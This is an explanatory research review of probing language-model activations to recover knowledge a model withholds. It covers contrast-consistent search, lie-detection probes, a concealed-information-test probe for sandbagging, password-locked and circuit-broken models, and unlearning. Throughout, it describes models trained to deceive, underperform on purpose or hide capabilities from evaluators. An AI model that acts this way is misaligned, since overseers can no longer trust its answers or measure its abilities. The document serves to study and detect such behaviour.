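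This may account for some of the largest gaps on multiple-choice tests. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found that probes beat the outputs of two models by about 20 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On four of five tests of academic knowledge, the lead was 0.2 points or less. On questions about age stereotypes, it was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

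In about half of the stereotype questions, the correct option is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose that option at most 27% of the time, and the probe chose it up to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give a definite answer even when its activations point to abstaining. Alternatively, the probe may have learned from its training examples how often that option is correct on this test.

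Some probes may be measuring how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would get it right. Probes that used a different model's activations did about as well as those that used the model's own, which the researchers attribute to models tending to get the same questions right. On questions where the models differed, probes that used the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Difficulty cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared answers to the same question.

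Visible features of an answer can also predict whether it is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than a probe did on the 4-billion-parameter model (an AUC of 0.95 against 0.82). The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which a reader can see without a probe.

### Facts that are hard to recall

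Recall failures probably explain much of the remaining gap. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model can represent the right answer and still write a wrong one because its training rewards likely text, which is not always true. Calderon and colleagues propose that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through activations.

Reasoning before answering helps a model most with facts it has encoded. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needed several steps of logic.

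Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall simple facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on simple factual questions rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4% with this filler, so the extra computation helped even when the text said nothing about the question. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts before answering.

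These experiments used the same source of questions as the 2025 study but different models, so it is unclear how many of the answers the 2025 models never gave would have appeared if those models had reasoned first. But some knowledge that a model fails to state in many direct attempts can clearly be recovered without a probe.

Recall failures are also most common for rare facts. Ye and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about subjects that appear only once in their training data. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of four-option questions about them correctly, while a probe scored 84%. The researchers warn against comparing these numbers directly because they measure different things. Accuracy rose to 68% in the 32-billion-parameter model while the probe's score stayed at 84%, which suggests the larger model was better at using what it had stored. For common subjects, even the 7-billion-parameter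 model's accuracy (87%) was above the probe's score (82%).

### What a tester can conclude

A disagreement between a probe and a model's output is not enough to show that the model is withholding anything. Suppose a tester flagged every question where a probe ranked the right answer first but the model never gave it in 1,000 tries. Gekhman and colleagues found that this happened on 9% of questions, so the tester would flag about 150 of their 1,700 questions for an average model, even though nobody had given these models a reason to hide anything.

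A more useful signal would be a disagreement rate well above that of a similar model that nobody suspects, on the same questions and with the same kind of probe. Comparing one model across conditions is better still, as with a password-locked model. (Whether probes work on models that hide answers deliberately is a separate question, which comes up later.)

Besides the usual black-box elicitation, the tester should try adjusting the threshold and asking the model to check a proposed answer. If any of this brings out the answer, an innocent failure becomes more plausible but not certain, because a model that withholds answers only in some contexts may respond to the same changes.

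## Does a probe read what the model believes, or something that goes along with it?

A probe can pick out right answers without reading what the model believes. It may have learned the task from its training labels, so that the knowledge is in the probe. It may detect the answer the model is about to give and output the opposite. It may also track a feature of the text that correlates with truth in the test questions, or track what a particular speaker would say. Researchers have a control for each of these possibilities, and a probe that passes one control can still fail another.

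### Did the probe learn the task itself?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical categories, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. It then trained probes on a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random category. "Cat" might always be category 17, for example. ELMo can't have learned these categories, so a probe can only predict them by memorising each word's category.

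A linear probe got 97.2% of the real categories right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's score on the real categories is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network did almost as well on the random ones.

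Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one category in a control task.

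Truth probes need a different version of the control. If a researcher labels statements at random and tests the probe on new statements, every probe will score about 50%, because nothing learned from random labels applies to the new statements. The risk is that a probe relies on some other feature that recurs in the training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's hidden states at different positions, and a probe could have done well by identifying the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels within each position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

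### Does it reverse the output?

Suppose a model lies on every question in a two-option test. The right answer is then always the option the model doesn't choose, so a probe trained on these lies can score perfectly by detecting which answer the model is about to give and choosing the other one. Such a probe would be useless to a tester, who could do the same by reading the output.

Using more options makes this much harder. If the model is about to answer D on a four-option question, ruling out D leaves three options, and a probe with no other information is right one time in three.

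It also helps to train the probe on honest answers and test it on dishonest ones. A probe that has only learned to detect the output will then choose the lie, and score close to zero. (A two-option probe in Dingeto's experiments scored 0.985 before a test of this kind and no better than chance after it.)

### Does it follow something else in the text?

Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements tend to share other properties too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list some that a probe could pick up instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true and contains no negation". They compare such a probe to an image classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to tell grass from sand and then call a cow on a beach a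 camel.

They tested negation by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Depending on the layer, the probes labelled 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 53–60%.

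Later work did much better on negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed a classifier that labelled 94% of simple statements correctly and detected 95% of more complex lies. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reports that the 2024 paper found that models encode truth together with whether a statement is negated, so a single direction can easily mix up the two.

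The words-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* scored close to 50% on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so word patterns do not explain how well the probes did there. This control cannot rule out that the probes read a property like "commonly believed", because the classifiers have no information about what people believe. Testing for that requires statements about which common belief is wrong.

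### Does it read what some speaker would say?

Language models learn from text by people who disagree, and representing what a given writer would say helps them predict what comes next. On plain facts, a probe that reads the writer's opinion gives the same results as one that reads the model's own.

The control is to have the model speak as a character who is wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight published probes on them. Many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character.

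These tests assume that the model still represents the facts correctly while it says something false. That is plausible for a model playing a part, but less certain for one trained to give false answers, because the training may have changed what it represents. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) addressed this with 13 model organisms whose written reasoning expressed the opposite of what they said. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that show up there. According to an online summary of the paper, most earlier trained model organisms do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Some results on them, good or bad, may therefore be weak evidence about lie detection.

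### A search without labels

People choose the labels, so a probe trained on them may learn people's mistakes, and it is hard to train one on questions that nobody can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

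The researcher writes each yes–no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves the model's activations for each version as a vector. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. To remove its effect from the activations, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector.

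A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true. If these are $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term alone by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence term penalises this, because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

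Here are four possible results for the question about cats, with invented numbers:

| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get a final answer, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the first row this is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so cats are mammals. In the last row it is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, so they are not, but the penalty is the same. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but its penalty doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%. (They also outline a way to settle this without labels.)

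CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. That was slightly better than the models' own answers, which averaged 67.2% with adjusted thresholds, but well below logistic regression trained with labels, which averaged 83.7%.

The test that came closest to a model withholding what it knows put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. These did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

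### Banana, Shed and Alice

Swapping the two probabilities, as in the first and last rows of the table, reverses the answer without changing the penalty. This works for any question or set of questions, so a probe that is right about every question can get the same penalty as one that is wrong about half of them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved two theorems about this problem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The first shows that a probe can achieve the lowest possible CCS penalty by tracking any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the CCS penalty are zero. The second theorem shows that any CCS probe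 can be converted into one that has the same penalty but gives any chosen set of answers. This theorem uses a slightly corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but the probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. A linear probe could follow the number of letters only if the activations encoded a combination of whether that number is even and whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". Most arbitrary properties are probably not encoded this way.

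Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each one. The accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. Many CCS probes instead detected which word had been added, with 100% accuracy. Whether a probe did this depended only on the random numbers its training started from.

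In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion on the question being tested. In its worked examples, Alice classified texts correctly, except those about companies, which she misclassified on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, though CCS did well on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answers.

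These experiments are artificial, and the prompt that stated Alice's opinion also said that everyone copies her answers. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion. But logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the right answers could still be read from the activations. CCS failed because its objective does not favor those answers over the other features.

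CCS can fail without planted distractions too. When Levinstein and Herrmann used it on simple facts and their negations, its penalty was close to zero, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. At two of the three layers they tried, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though CCS subtracts the averages to prevent this.

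### Can label-free methods be repaired?

Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

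*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising them before looking for a truth direction. This should work against "Banana" and "Shed", which split the activations into two obvious clusters, but it gives no way to tell the model's own view from a character's.

To find out why CCS works when it does, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of its two loss terms, on five datasets where the full method scored 87–100%. The confidence term alone gave 81–100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60–70%. So the logical idea behind the method contributed little to its accuracy. The confidence term pushes the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most, and in these datasets one of those directions often separated true statements from false ones.

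Their own version of CCS looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation are opposite, relative to how much the activations vary. It has an exact solution, so it does not depend on random starting values, and its accuracy is similar to CCS's. The solution also indicates how many separate contrasts a dataset contains. CCS was unreliable on datasets with more than one, so a researcher can use the count as a warning.

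Dingeto's method can also run almost without labels, using them only to choose among candidate directions. To find those directions, it subtracts the average of a question's answer options from each option and takes the main directions in which the results vary. On three multiple-choice tests its accuracy was 0.812, 0.889 and 0.788, compared with 0.825, 0.898 and 0.854 for the labelled version. Dingeto argues that comparing options within a question avoids the problem of prominent features. But CCS also compares two answers to the same question, and it still followed Alice, so this method would probably also follow a character who favours one option.

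### Is the information used?

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the answer can be decoded from the activations. Liu and colleagues note that the model may not use that answer, and that it may have the answer even when a probe fails to find it. Activations carry a lot of information about the text, and later layers may leave much of it unused.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with someone who forecasts stock prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. By reversing everything the uncle says, the forecaster gets accurate predictions from his advice. The uncle does not believe these predictions, since he buys stocks according to his own forecasts. A probe may likewise turn a model's activations into accurate answers that do not affect what the model does.

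An intervention, which changes the activations while the model runs, can test this. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the logistic regression direction classified well but, unlike the difference-of-means direction, had little effect on the smaller Llama 2's verdicts.

Interventions need controls as well. A large enough change to the activations in any direction may disrupt the model, so researchers compare the edit with edits of the same size in random directions. An edit may also make the model more likely to output a certain letter without affecting how it judges the answer. Dingeto's edits passed controls for both problems, but removing the direction did not show that the model needs it. Adding a direction can show that it is enough to change an answer, but testing whether it is necessary requires removing it. Even removal may be inconclusive, because a model may represent the same information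 in several places and manage without one of them.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a more demanding test. In their hypothetical example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher edits its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, the model should recommend the newspaper. This would show that the model combines the representation with other information to reach a decision, whereas a changed answer to "Is this statement true?" might show only that the direction controls the words "true" and "false". They also point out that true beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for being honest, so the expected effect of an edit depends on the model's goal.

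### What would make it a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic, and rewording a statement does not change it.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
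- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Current truth directions do well on accuracy. The evidence on coherence and uniformity is mixed, because some probes lose much of their accuracy on paraphrases and new subjects. Interventions provide some evidence that models use these directions, mostly in simple true-or-false judgments. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets all four criteria. They think it would then be much less helpful to speak of beliefs.

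Some critics think language models cannot have beliefs even in principle. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a basic language model only predicts sequences of words, and so knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. An investor may care only about making a profit, but still needs beliefs about companies to do so. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict text. They add that accurate beliefs are not useful in every environment, so whether a given model has them is largely an empirical question.

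*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a related objection, arguing that because of how models are trained, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" would represent something about words, not about Paris. Goldstein and Levinstein deny that training a model to predict words implies that it doesn't represent the world. Researchers sometimes find patterns inside a model that mirror the structure of something in the world, but *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns against concluding too quickly that these patterns represent it.

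Researchers can also test whether a model behaves as if it had beliefs, without looking inside it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one set of beliefs could account for a model's different outputs. Such a set explained the outputs of some early models poorly and those of highly capable models well. A skeptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

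A tester looking for withheld knowledge can avoid much of this dispute, because such knowledge is only an ability under a stated condition and need not be a belief. The distinction between the model and the speaker is harder to avoid. On questions that people can check, a probe that reads what a well-informed person would say may score as well as one that reads what the model knows. Their answers differ only where the model knows better than people do, which is the central difficulty in ELK.

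## Can a probe recover the answer from a model that hides it?

A probe can often recover an answer that a model hides if the tester has a list of candidate answers and the model still represents the right one. Most of the direct evidence comes from Dingeto, who in September 2026 adapted a test psychologists had developed for criminal suspects. Dingeto also tried the probe on models after unlearning and mostly found nothing.

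### The Concealed Information Test

In the best-known lie detector test, examiners ask suspects directly whether they committed the crime and measure their bodily reactions. Most researchers think this test lacks a scientific basis, according to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012). No reaction is specific to lying, and such questions agitate honest suspects too.

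In the *Concealed Information Test*, the examiner looks for knowledge instead. The examiner asks about a detail that only the culprit should know, such as the colour of a stolen bag (an example from *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample*). The suspect is shown the right answer among several plausible wrong ones while the examiner measures their skin conductance, breathing, heart rate or brain activity. People react more strongly to things that are significant to them, so a suspect who keeps reacting most strongly to the right answer probably recognises it.

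An innocent suspect can react most strongly to the right option only by luck, and with five options per question, the chance of doing so six times in a row is 1 in 15,625.

In an early experiment, the psychologist David Lykken had some volunteers commit mock crimes. The test identified 88% of them and flagged nobody who was innocent. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, found an average hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The test did worse in two studies of real Israeli police cases, missing 42% and 20% of guilty suspects, although the examiners had asked only two or so questions per case. If details of the crime leak, the test can also flag an innocent person who recognises them from a newspaper.

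A positive result shows that someone knows a detail, not that they are lying or guilty. This suits the study of withheld knowledge, where the aim is also to find out what the model knows.

### From skin conductance to activations

Dingeto's version, Probe of Internal Recognition, gives a model a multiple-choice question and saves the residual stream vector at the last token of each option, before the model writes an answer.

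The tester first needs some calibration questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, the tester subtracts the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the right option, then averages the results:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,\text{right}} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} x_{q,j}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the set of calibration questions, $k$ is the number of options and $x_{q,j}$ is the vector for option $j$ of question $q$. This is a difference of means, except that each subtraction takes place within one question.

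On a new question, each option gets the score $r_j = w \cdot x_j$, and the probe picks the option with the highest score. Dingeto calls the share of questions on which this is the right option *recognition*. A second number, the divergence, compares the probe's choice with the model's:

$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\text{output}}$$

Suppose a tester asks which planet is the largest and offers (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Venus and (D) Saturn. The options get recognition scores of 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so the probe picks Jupiter. If the model answers D, the divergence is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, which suggests the model is hiding the answer. If it answers B, the divergence is zero. A model that knows nothing about planets might have scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so its divergence would be at most 0.2 for any answer.

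Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs neither a separate model known to be honest nor an outside collection of true statements. The tester still needs an answer key for the calibration questions and a condition in which the model answers them honestly.

### Answers that models hid

Dingeto tested five kinds of hiding. The simplest was to tell models to answer contrary to what they knew. Two others used models trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, one version gave wrong answers and the other imitated a weaker model.

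The last two models came from other researchers. One was password-locked, and the other was a *circuit-broken model*, a password-locked model trained further to change its internal states, as well as its output, when the password is absent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that this extra training is meant to make the hidden capability harder to bring out.

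| How the model came to hide answers | Recognition, hidden answers | Recognition, unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (eight models) | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Training to answer wrongly | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Training to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locking | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |

The eight models in the first row come from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, so the result does not depend on one developer's way of training. The scores on unknown questions are a little higher than the 0.25 expected from guessing. This is not surprising, because a question counts as unknown if the model fails it under even one ordering of the options, and the model may still lean toward the right answer. The wording of the options can also hint at the answer.

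The circuit-broken model is the most surprising case, because its training targeted the internal states, yet recognition was only 0.03 lower than in the password-locked model. One possible reason is that the states can change a great deal without changing how the options rank. If the training adds the same vector $v$ to every option's state, every score shifts by $w \cdot v$ and the order stays the same.

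The weakest result is for the model that imitates a weaker one, with recognition of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.74). This model may be the most realistic of those trained. Unlike a model that aims for wrong answers, it may not need to work out the right ones. If so, the probe works best on models that aim for wrong answers, which is a rather crude kind of sandbagging.

These figures for hidden answers cover only questions the model knew well enough to get right in every ordering. A tester would not know in advance which questions those were. If a model knew 60% of a test this well, and recognition was 0.85 on those questions and 0.30 on the rest, the probe would pick the right option 63% of the time overall.

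### Does the probe just reverse the output?

To check that the probe was not just reversing the model's output, Dingeto found the probe's direction using honest answers and tested it on cases where the model hid the right answer. The probe did not follow the false answer in any of the eight models, although a separate control could read the model's chosen option from the activations. The activations apparently contained both the right answer and the wrong one the model planned to give.

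Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the direction. This involved *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. On questions that Gemma 2 9B knew, Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations at the tokens of a wrong option:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha w$$

The model then chose that option with probability 0.189, compared with 0.005 for random directions. Larger values of $\alpha$ had more effect. Dingeto also tried adding the direction that makes the model print the option's letter at the same tokens. This had no effect, so the original edit was not simply promoting a letter. In a second model, Phi-4, the original edit gave a probability of 0.122.

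This is decent evidence that the direction affects how these models choose answers. But more than 80% of the time, the edit did not make the model choose the wrong option, so the choice probably depends on other things too.

### Telling hiding from ignorance

In a real audit, a tester sees a wrong answer and has to decide whether the model knew the right one. Dingeto's detector uses the divergence for this. It takes its direction from the *base model*, the model before sandbagging training, and applies it to the sandbagging model's activations. In the model that Dingeto trained to answer wrongly, this direction still found 82% of the hidden answers, compared with 30% for a classifier that used only the text of the options.

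The detector separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.718, a much weaker result than finding 82% of the answers. This is partly because the divergence is rarely zero on unknown questions, since some option always gets the highest score and a model that is guessing will usually output a different one.

The best black-box detector, which used only the model's outputs, had an AUC of 0.645. The probe's higher AUC is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither detector is reliable enough to be trusted on a single answer.

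On the two models from other researchers, the probe did better in absolute terms but had little or no advantage:

| Model | Probe | Black-box cues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The black-box detector did well because these models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Dingeto also gave the probe an advantage by optimising it and letting it use several layers. The combined detector beat both others, so the activations contained some information that the outputs did not.

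A probe should have a larger advantage over black-box methods when a model lies confidently. To check this, Dingeto told Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers, grouped these by the model's confidence in them, and compared them with its honest answers to the same questions. As the wrong answers became more confident, the black-box AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the probe's stayed near 0.95. This result comes from a single model. Separating lies from honest answers is also easier than separating hidden answers from unknown ones, because the model knows the answer whether it lies or not.

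### Questions without options

Many questions do not come with a list of answers. For these, Dingeto made a list by sampling answers from the model, some in a condition that brought out its real ability and some in the condition where it might hide answers. Dingeto then put each distinct answer after the question in a short text, and the probe read the last token.

The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. On an honest model, the probe picked a correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. The answer the model gave most often was correct 56% of the time, so the probe used information that a vote among the samples did not capture.

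The figure was 74% for a model that Dingeto had trained to sandbag on such questions. But a classifier that saw only the text reached 68%, so most of this success could have come from the wording. The right answer to a factual question is often the one that best fits the question.

Detecting that the model was hiding an answer worked better than picking out the answer. The divergence was of little use for detection, because a list of the model's own answers nearly always contains one it recognises. Dingeto instead used the highest recognition score, reasoning that a model that doesn't know the answer will not strongly recognise any candidate. This gave an AUC of 0.776, 0.123 higher than a detector based on the model's behaviour.

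But part of the list came from the condition that brings out the model's real ability, such as a prompt with the trigger. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* notes that an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. Without answers from that condition, the list might never include the right one. Gekhman and colleagues found that even models that were not hiding anything often failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 tries. So the experiment shows that the signal exists outside multiple-choice tests, but the method is not yet a practical way to recover an unknown secret.

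### Hiding and erasure

Next, Dingeto tested whether the probe could tell hidden knowledge from knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. The main unlearning method was *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with their benchmark of hazardous knowledge. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU chooses a random vector and trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to it. Text on other subjects should produce the same activations as before. The penalty looks like this:

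$$\lVert h(\text{unwanted text}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(\text{other text}) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{other text}) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the vector at a chosen layer, $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how far along $u$ the target lies, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the second goal.

In Gemma 2 9B, the unlearning method RMU lowered recognition from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 on questions the model never knew. In Qwen2.5-7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.85 to 0.36, also about the level for unknown questions. A different unlearning method lowered it to 0.38. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered recognition only from 0.91 to 0.46.

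Dingeto concludes that the same reading distinguishes a model that will not answer from one that cannot. The contrast with the password-locked and circuit-broken models is large, but the result for Gemma 2 9B, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.49, is too imprecise to show that all the answers are gone. If each answer were either as readable as before or as unreadable as an unknown one, a recognition of 0.49 would mean that more than a quarter of the answers were still readable.

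The loss also spread beyond the target. When Dingeto unlearned only computer security, recognition fell to 0.34 for that subject, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama-3.1-8B. After RMU, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 10,000-fold on text about the unwanted subjects and 100-fold on related text that it was supposed to keep, but not on general text. A model that had never studied a subject would probably do much better than that, so the increase looks more like disrupted processing than ignorance.

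### What a silent readout proves

When the probe finds nothing after RMU, the answer is no longer readable in the usual way while the model runs, but the weights may still hold it. RMU pushes the vectors for all four options toward the same target, $c\,u$. If they all reached it, the probe would give every option the same score, even if the weights still held the fact. In the version that Li and colleagues first described, the training changes only three layers, so whatever the other layers store is unchanged.

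Li and colleagues found that linear probes did only slightly better than chance after their unlearning, and took this as a sign that the method did more than mask the information. Later experiments contradict that interpretation, or at least show that probing was too weak a test. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining models on other facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that an internal readout from an RMU model stayed near chance, yet light retraining restored nearly all of the model's original accuracy.

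Such a recovery could in principle come from learning the facts anew. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared an RMU model with one whose developers had filtered the subject out of its training data. The RMU model needed at most 50 steps of training to reach the level of a model without filtering or unlearning, while the filtered model needed 350, so the RMU model was evidently not learning the subject from scratch.

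Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a model that certainly contained the hidden facts. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to stop it from giving some of them. Its accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining it on other birthdays raised that accuracy to 83%, while a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays reached only 31% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger expect that the test might still miss hidden knowledge if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network.

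Dingeto accepts that retraining can bring back unlearned knowledge and claims only that the probe can't read it in the model as deployed. But RMU does not fully meet even Dingeto's looser standard for erasure, which is that prompts and triggers cannot bring the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge with specially constructed prompts, without changing the model's weights. Some of what Dingeto classifies as erased is therefore better described as hidden in a way that this probe cannot read.

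Other kinds of probe can sometimes recover the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new output layer on the activations of each layer, which let it write an answer instead of choosing among options. They trained it on 80% of the questions that a model was supposed to forget and tested it on the rest. One question was about the year a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party. After unlearning, one model answered 2004, but the new output layer gave the correct year, 2005, using activations from three layers before the end. The method also recovered substantial information about hazardous biology from an RMU model that had appeared free of it when tested with linear probes.

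A model's output can provably omit information that is fully present in its activations. Suppose moving the model's final activation vector in some direction adds the same amount to every token's score. Softmax cancels a change shared by all tokens, so the output probabilities stay the same. Anything the model encodes along that direction does not affect its answers, but a probe can still find it.

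A new output layer has many weights to train, however, and it may learn something about the subject from its training questions. The best control is a model that was never trained on the facts. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to examine 398 models that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then undergone unlearning. The researchers checked how often an author's name was among the ten tokens that the middle layers most strongly suggested, even though the model did not say it. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in the control. Unlearning had moved the typical model less than a third of the way from the original model's rate to the control's.

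Models with more of this residual access also relearned the facts faster. But the measure predicted which individual facts would come back no better than chance (AUC 0.504). A developer could use it to compare unlearned models, but not to certify that a particular fact is gone.

A low probe score can also be misleading for a simpler reason. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to tell memorised passages from others. After one form of erasure, the probe's accuracy fell below chance, which an auditor might record as a success. The two kinds of passage were still separable, but the old probe now tended to label them the wrong way round. An auditor should therefore train a new probe after unlearning before concluding that there is nothing left to read. (This probe detected whether the model had memorised a passage, which is less than reading out its contents.)

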